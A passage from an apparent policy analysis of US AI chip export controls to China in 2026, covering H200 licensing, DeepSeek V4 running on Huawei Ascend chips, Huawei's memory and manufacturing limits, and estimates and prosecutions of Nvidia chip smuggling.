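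The condition on weights could also restrict open releases. Alibaba and other Chinese buyers run clouds, and Chinese labs often publish their models. If BIS enforced the wording strictly, a lab that trained a model on H200s rented from one of these clouds would need the agency's permission to release the weights openly, because doing so would pass them to anyone who wanted them.

The new review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company could therefore get a license for H200s more easily for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

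The rule does not mention a payment, but the government could collect its 25 percent through a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to enter the United States before Nvidia can export them. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* explains that the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

### How many chips arrived

Chinese customs officials told shipping agents in January that H200s could not enter the country. Later that month, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Beijing approved imports of several hundred thousand, mainly for three internet companies. The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200 AI* described this as an attempt to balance companies' need for chips against the growth of the domestic industry. The government had also discussed making companies buy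 a quota of Chinese chips in return for import permission.

By May, the United States had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities, partly because they passed through American territory, a route that let Washington collect its tariff.

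In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. China's main economic planning agency still had to approve every purchase, and it wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

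CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that by November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each and some 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If five companies each had that many, the total would be 50,000, or one-fifteenth of the 750,000 that the United States had licensed by May. An unknown number also came in through intermediaries. The total could be higher, because Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough to buy about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. But Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, and customers may have left some of their chips in Hong Kong.

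Ten thousand H200s are a useful addition for one company. At 32 chips per copy, they could run about 310 copies of Kimi K3. The chips in Hong Kong could run nearly 19,000. In the meantime, they tie up about 85 million gigabytes of scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as much as 290,000 B300s contain, although it is an older type.

On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Nvidia's Colette Kress gave no reason. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to show regulators that it put compliance first. The January rule remained in force, so the halt was, at least formally, the company's decision.

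### Millions of orders for a workstation card

Chinese companies turned to a weaker chip they could buy without a license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (The Indian Express) reports that Nvidia might deliver only 5 to 10 percent of them, starting in early 2027. The same companies had shown little interest in a similar card in 2025, when they still hoped to get a better one.

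The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. It costs about $136 per gigabyte, compared with $191 for the H200. But Nvidia designs the H200 to work in large linked groups and the RTX PRO 5500 to work inside a single powerful computer. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 19 RTX PRO 5500s, which would have to exchange data over much slower connections than H200s use, so the card suits smaller models better.

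### The case for selling, and the replies

Huang has argued for years that the United States gains when Chinese companies build on Nvidia's chips. In a December 3 statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) wrote that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." Kessler defended the January rule similarly, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem." Huang also warns that a ban would leave the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, who could use the income to improve their products and then compete abroad.

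Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, and the orders for two million H200s would have been worth about $54 billion. But Nvidia can grow without those sales. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and licensed Hopper sales to China made up only $2.4 billion, or 2 percent, of that. Memory and packaging were also so scarce that Nvidia could probably have used the same supplies to make and sell other chips. The company says licensed sales to China would not affect its American customers. A 25 percent tariff on the full $2.4 billion would bring the government at most $600 million.

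Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that sales would make China dependent. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he wrote, "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." He argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that American chips would only give it "a big boost" during the many years this will take. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so Amodei also has an interest in the outcome.

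Beijing's behavior in 2026 supports Amodei's position on dependence. The government has left 600,000 chips in a warehouse while Chinese companies are short of them, so it is not going to let those companies become dependent on Nvidia. The companies' orders show that they might become dependent if the government allowed it.

Chinese officials hesitated partly because they feared that imports would slow the domestic industry, which gives some support to Huang's prediction that they would. But that fear also makes it difficult to use chip sales to slow Chinese rivals. Beijing can keep out any chip it expects to hurt Huawei, and if it admits one, it has probably concluded that China will benefit. When it keeps a chip out, Chinese chipmakers get a protected market whether or not the United States allows the sale.

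Opponents in Congress put more weight on military use. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of risking national security to raise Nvidia's profits. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China*, a 2025 Reuters investigation found that Chinese universities and data centers had obtained H200s before any legal sales, and suggested that some had reached military facilities.

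Supporters of sales can answer that the January rule bans military users and makes buyers screen their customers. But BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to verify which users are civilian. It is also unclear how carefully officials reviewed license applications. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Still, a weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can probably get them illegally even under a strict ban. Refusing licenses does more to limit how much AI can be used across the whole economy, including by companies that supply the military.

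The shortage of inference capacity is therefore the better argument against selling. Mint wrote in 2025 that the chip shortage hurt Chinese companies more in serving models than in training them, and the orders for RTX cards suggest this was still true a year later. A chip that is weak at training but good at decode is thus close to what these companies need most. It also brings China high-bandwidth memory that American rules stop Chinese chipmakers from buying separately.

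The reply is that China can increasingly make chips of this class itself. By January 2026, Huawei had chips that rivaled the H20's performance but nothing close to the H200. An H20 sold in 2026 would take business from Huawei, while an H200 would give Chinese companies a chip they could not buy at home. Huang's argument therefore now fits the H20 better than the H200, the chip Washington agreed to license. Beijing seems to see the difference too. In July, officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should use Chinese processors for inference wherever possible.

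## DeepSeek V4 and Huawei: replacing American chips

Chinese officials who want companies to run AI on domestic processors are relying mainly on Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The most important test of these chips so far is DeepSeek V4, a family of open-weight models from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. It was released on April 24, 2026, and supported Huawei's chips from the first day. By December, DeepSeek was serving a later version to large numbers of users on Ascends, at a little over half the speed of a rival chip. Huawei's larger problem is that it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to build as many accelerators as its customers want.

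### A model short of machines

V4-Pro, the larger model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning.

DeepSeek designed V4 to need little memory. It trained the experts to work with 4-bit weights and shrank the KV cache by merging the stored entries of neighboring tokens. Some layers read only the merged entries that matter for the next token, while others merge entries far more heavily and read all of the results. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 10 percent as much cache and 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2. The same free memory can therefore hold about ten times as many long conversations.

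DeepSeek still could not serve everyone. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen) reports that DeepSeek warned throughput would be limited until Huawei's Ascend 950PR supernodes "ship at scale" in the second half of the year. According to Geo News (2026), DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and expected the Pro price to fall sharply once the supernodes arrived.

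The price fell much sooner than that and then rose again:

| V4-Pro | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Launch in April | $3.48 |
| 75 percent discount, permanent from May | $0.87 |
| From August 16, busy hours | $3.96 |
| From August 16, other hours | $1.98 |

DeepSeek gave no reason for the May price cut, but it cannot have come from a large supply of Ascend 950s, which were not due until later in the year. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* notes that other companies were raising prices at the time because of growing computing costs.

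DeepSeek said it raised prices in August "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The company was also raising money and preparing to sell shares, so it had reason to want more revenue. But charging half price outside busy hours makes most sense if its machines are full during the day. DeepSeek also limits each account to 500 simultaneous requests for V4-Pro and 2,500 for Flash, according to the reseller APIYI. The price of cached input, which makes up most of what a coding agent sends, rose 12-fold during busy hours, far more than the price of output.

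DeepSeek has only partly delivered the cheaper service it promised. Compared with its launch price, V4-Pro costs 43 percent less outside busy hours but 14 percent more during them.

### Which chips trained V4, and which run it

DeepSeek has not disclosed what hardware it used to train V4, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here*. Gordon (2026) writes in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek credited Ascend processors. Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of the training of Flash, the smaller model (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). Chow and Chen write that the leading Chinese models still depend on advanced American chips for training.

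In June, a Huawei-led team post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's previous generation of chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from text (33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro) and usually takes far less computing than that initial training. The team started from DeepSeek's finished weights, so its work shows that Ascends can modify a model of this size, but not that they could have trained it from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding with inference but struggling with training.

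There is better evidence about serving, although it concerns a different model. On December 1, DeepSeek published live figures for V4.1 Flash, which reportedly has 552 billion parameters (0dev's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Launches on China's National Supercomputing Internet*), about a third as many as V4-Pro. They cover the Ascend 950DT and a competing chip that DeepSeek did not name:

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
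|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Output speed of one request | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s |
| Revenue per card per hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that people in the industry generally think the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, which the United States does not normally allow China to buy. The serving software that DeepSeek released the same day runs on both Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and the Ascend 950, so the company probably uses both. It has not said how it divides traffic between them or which chips run V4-Pro.

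Caching is a major reason for the short wait for an answer. Requests averaged 98,440 tokens, but 97.2 percent of the input came from the cache, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The Ascends therefore read only about 2,800 new tokens per request. They would compare less well on long documents that were not already cached, because reading those takes much more arithmetic.

Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that revenue per card does not settle which chip is the better buy, because DeepSeek did not publish what it paid. Market prices allow a rough comparison. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for an Ascend 950DT in September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). An Nvidia B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China in April, or 875,000 yuan per accelerator. If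 the rival Nvidia chip costs that much, it brings in 2.7 times the Ascend's revenue for 3.5 times the price, so the Ascend is the better buy. At the American price of about $69,000 per accelerator, the Nvidia chip would be the better buy by a wide margin. The comparison favors the Ascend somewhat, because the Nvidia prices include the rest of the server and a B200 costs less than a B300.

At 118 yuan an hour, a 950DT running constantly would bring in revenue equal to its price in about 88 days. DeepSeek measured that rate on a busy afternoon, and the card is only part of the cost of a data center. But even a much lower rate would explain why Chinese companies keep buying these cards.

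### The Ascend 950 beside Nvidia's chips

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and the 950DT is for decode and training. Epoch AI lists the total processing performance (TPP) of both as 8,000.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
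| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H20, later version | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 | about 4,500 trillion | about 54,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

Reuters reported in the spring that the 950PR "significantly outperforms" the H20 but trails the H200 (The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*). That is right for arithmetic, where Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT are both more than three times as fast as the H20 and half as fast as the H200. For decode, the H20 is still better on paper than either Ascend chip, because the 950PR has a third of its memory bandwidth and the 950DT has five-sixths.

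A 950DT can serve roughly four times as many users at once as an H20 before each new user slows down the rest. It can read 8 trillion 4-bit weights per second, so arithmetic replaces memory speed as the limit at about 1,000 ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 63 tokens per weight read, compared with 15 for the H20.

The 950 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed, which neither the H20 nor the H200 can do. V4 as DeepSeek designed it gains little from this, because it multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit values, which existing chips do no faster than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. To use the faster 4-bit arithmetic, an operator would have to round the 8-bit values to 4 bits too.

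Many of the cards Huawei ships are weaker than the table suggests. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes how Huawei sorts processors and memory by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, so the 950 comes in many variants. Epoch AI expects most 950DTs made in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory.

A chip's performance can depend as much on its software as on its specifications. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, AMD's engineers made V4 run more than 100 times as fast on their chips within 26 days of its release. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software is still far less mature than Nvidia's, which would make the real performance gap wider than the chips' specifications suggest.

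### Joining weak chips into a strong machine

Huawei's answer to a weaker chip is to link more of them. The machine in DeepSeek's December figures joins 128 cards, and Nvidia's GB300 rack has 72 GPUs. If every 950DT had its full memory, the totals would be:

| | 128 Ascend 950DTs | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 128 quadrillion | about 324 quadrillion |
| Memory | 18.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
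| Memory bandwidth | 512 TB/s | 576 TB/s |

The Huawei machine has nearly 90 percent of the Nvidia rack's memory and bandwidth, but only 40 percent of its arithmetic speed. An older Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 Ascend 910Cs and has more than twice the memory and bandwidth of a GB300 rack. Such machines suit a mixture-of-experts model like V4 for the same reason Moonshot recommends supernodes for Kimi K3.

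Linking chips increases a machine's total output much more than the speed of a single answer. Doubling the number of GPUs made Kimi K3 only 6 percent faster for a single user. The same limit may partly explain why a request on DeepSeek's Ascends ran at 58 percent of the rival's speed.

The network is also expensive. Nvidia's 72 GPUs sit close enough together for copper cables, but the CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, and signals between racks have to travel through optical fiber. Every fiber link needs a transceiver at each end, and each transceiver costs money, uses power and can fail. The whole system draws roughly four times as much power as the Nvidia rack it competed with in 2025 but does less than twice as much arithmetic.

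China can afford the extra electricity that weaker chips use. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with dozens of data centers, a kilowatt-hour costs about 0.36 yuan, less than half the price in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Builders there typically finish a data center in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Even if each Ascend used 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the electricity would cost about 0.72 yuan an hour, compared with revenue of 118 yuan. It is therefore sensible for China to make up for weak chips by using more power. But more power can't make up for a shortage of chips, and a design that uses 128 cards where Nvidia's uses 72 makes that shortage worse.

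### Why Huawei cannot make more

The United States restricts Huawei's access to foreign factories, factory equipment and memory. Since 2020, a version of the foreign direct product rule has barred foreign chipmakers from making Huawei's processors without a license. Huawei still obtained TSMC-made processors through an intermediary, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found them in the 910C. In January 2025, BIS told foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. Foundries can set aside this presumption only if the customer is an approved designer or a trusted company confirms that the chip is too small to be controlled.

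That leaves SMIC, China's leading foundry. Export controls keep it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest GPUs.

SMIC also produces more defective chips. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is roughly:

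good share = e^(−D × A)

*D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the chip. The 910C has two pieces of silicon, each about 665 square millimeters. With a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26 percent of such pieces would work. Huawei cut the size to about 400 square millimeters for the 950, which would raise the share to 45 percent. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why the new chip is smaller. SMIC plans to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

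Memory is the tighter limit for now. BIS restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have since turned increasingly to a gray market, often at several times the normal price, as Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reports. Huawei has passed the cost on, raising the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent within two months and that of the 950PR from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000.

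The scarcity also explains the two versions of the 950. Prefill needs less bandwidth, so Huawei can use cheaper memory for the 950PR and save its HBM for the 950DT. Huawei describes both types of memory as its own HBM technology, but Epoch AI argues, based on a picture of the 950PR, that the chip's memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

### How many chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

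| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is the least certain part. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that nobody had named the source of Huawei's. The true figure may be lower, or more of the memory may be foreign.

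To convert the chips into H100 equivalents, Epoch AI compares their TPP with the H100's 15,832. A 950 counts as 8,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 0.5 of an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s equal about 540,000 H100s. Adding the 910Cs brings Huawei's total to 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

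The 910Cs account for nearly 40 percent of Huawei's total, about 340,000 H100 equivalents. They depend on foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Huawei therefore has to replace a large part of this year's output before it can grow.

A conversion based on arithmetic speed may still overstate Huawei's capacity to serve models. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes another Epoch AI measure, which estimates how many long agent sessions a chip can handle. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on this measure, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only a little over twice as fast, because the measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which have far too little memory bandwidth to decode well.

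### All of China against one company

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in late 2025 that the United States had about five times as much computing power as China. That would give China at most a sixth of the world's total, or about 17 percent. The same analysis puts Google at about 15 percent, OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. Epoch AI puts Google's share higher, at about a quarter. On either estimate, Google has at least about as much computing power as all of China.

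Satellite images suggest a similar gap between individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's flagship campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computers. That makes it one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

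The gap between China and the United States is much smaller when measured by data center power, though this is only a rough guide to AI computing capacity. China has about 24 gigawatts in operation and another 50 under construction or announced, while the United States has 56 in operation, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság. Many data centers do ordinary computing, and Huawei's Ascend chips do less work per gigawatt than Nvidia's Blackwells.

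The AI Futures Project adds that building a leading model depends on how much computing power one developer can gather. American capacity is split among rival companies, so China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its own in a single project. China showed little sign of doing this in 2026, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were competing for the same Ascend chips.

### Held back, or pushed to compete

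Supporters of the controls can point to DeepSeek itself, which blamed scarce computing power for V4-Pro's limits and high price. Six months later, Shan and Patel still wrote that it "cannot buy the compute it needs". Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Nvidia's B300 is rated 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's entire usable HBM supply that year would raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

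Critics can point to Huawei's revenue from AI chips, which was on course to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, while Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, shortly before V4's release, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if a DeepSeek model came out first on Huawei. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) cites reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips.

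The software has changed most. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that Chinese chips used to support new models months later than Nvidia's, but several ran V4 on the day it came out. An analyst in the state-run Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* argues that small companies can now build on DeepSeek's released code instead of starting from scratch. They will still have a lot to do, because the release leaves out DeepSeek's cache system and the software that spreads requests across machines.

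Both readings fit the evidence because the limits on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers, while the limits on memory and factory equipment keep it from serving them all. The second effect was stronger in 2026. Huawei had more orders than it could fill, so extra demand mostly raised its prices, and it could not use the higher revenue to buy HBM because nobody was allowed to sell it any.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows, although Nvidia would by then get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. If Washington relaxed the chip controls then, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's hardware again but would already have the software to do without it.

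## Smuggled chips and proposals to verify where chips are

Huawei cannot make enough accelerators for Chinese AI companies, and smuggled Nvidia chips fill part of the gap. By the best available estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about as much computing power as xAI had at the time. That is enough to serve a near-frontier model to a very large number of users. Congress is now close to requiring safeguards, such as location tracking, on advanced chips sent abroad. These safeguards would make large diversions harder to hide, but location data would not show who is using the chips.

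### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling in two ways. The first method adds up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusts that figure down for exaggeration and up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which gives about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

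The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) published that figure, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on China and technology, added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI converted the figures to H100 equivalents, shown here with 90 percent ranges:

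| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI took its figures for the number and size of vendors largely from CNAS. It assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the computing power on its list of cases.

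Customs records provide a separate check on estimates of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for about 100,000 chips. Trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Still, a gap this large on one route makes the lower estimates easier to believe than a total near zero.

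ChinaTalk sets smuggling beside China's other sources of computing power:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips provide a quarter of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI's higher estimate would make it about a third.

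### What the smuggled chips could run

About half of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks reached China in 2025 were Nvidia's Blackwells, mostly B200s and B300s. Kimi K3 needs 16 B200s, so 140,000 of them could run 8,750 copies. If each copy handled the 48 coding sessions that LMSYS ran on eight accelerators, they could run 420,000 agents at once.

The real number would be lower, because many of the chips are scattered. Some vendors describe orders of 200 or 300 chips, enough for 12 to 18 copies of K3. ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. But the biggest alleged diversions involved complete servers, which are much easier to turn into a public AI service than loose cards.

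Comparisons in H100 equivalents exaggerate how much smuggling adds to China's capacity to serve models, because they measure only arithmetic speed. By that measure, the smuggled chips have three times the computing power of the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally. But those H20s have more than 140 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while the smuggled chips have perhaps 50 to 85 million, depending on the mix of chip models. Decode, the stage in which a model generates its output, depends heavily on memory, so the H20s probably added more decode capacity than the smuggled chips did.

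Smugglers seem to have had plenty to sell in late 2025, since B300 servers then cost only slightly more in China than in the United States. The gap had widened sharply by April 2026, after a crackdown, so enforcement seems to restrict supply. But it may not deter buyers. If an accelerator bought at the April price brought in the 318 yuan an hour that DeepSeek reported for an unnamed rival to the Ascend, its revenue would match its purchase price after about 115 days of constant use.

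Moonshot may be using banned chips too. According to Chinese financing filings cited in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the company rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner is reportedly a drone distributor, and its supplier was a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Small users need far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. If they were gathered in one place, 56 chips could run a copy of K3 for a laboratory. Purchases of that size would be hard to stop even with very strict enforcement.

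### Three prosecutions

Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale to a company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, which sends the chips on to China. Brokers in China can sell them fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. Grunewald writes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for.

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a Supermicro co-founder, over servers worth about $2.5 billion. The charges remain unproven. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its orders would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and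 Thailand has only a few hundred.

A much smaller American case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal. It involved 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. They would be worth about $44 million at $25,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for similar cases. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI estimates that the case involves about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. The executive has pleaded not guilty.

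### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion by November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have Chinese ties. If a Chinese parent controlled Megaspeed, Megaspeed would have needed American licenses even for chips in Malaysia.

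US officials also suspect that Megaspeed sent chips to China. In late 2025, Nvidia audited the company at the government's request and found about 86,000 of its chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many chips were in them. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Epoch AI thinks that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 chips could have reached China.

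The matter became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials suspect her of working for Beijing. She faces no public charges, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that month that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on November 12 and returned on November 23.

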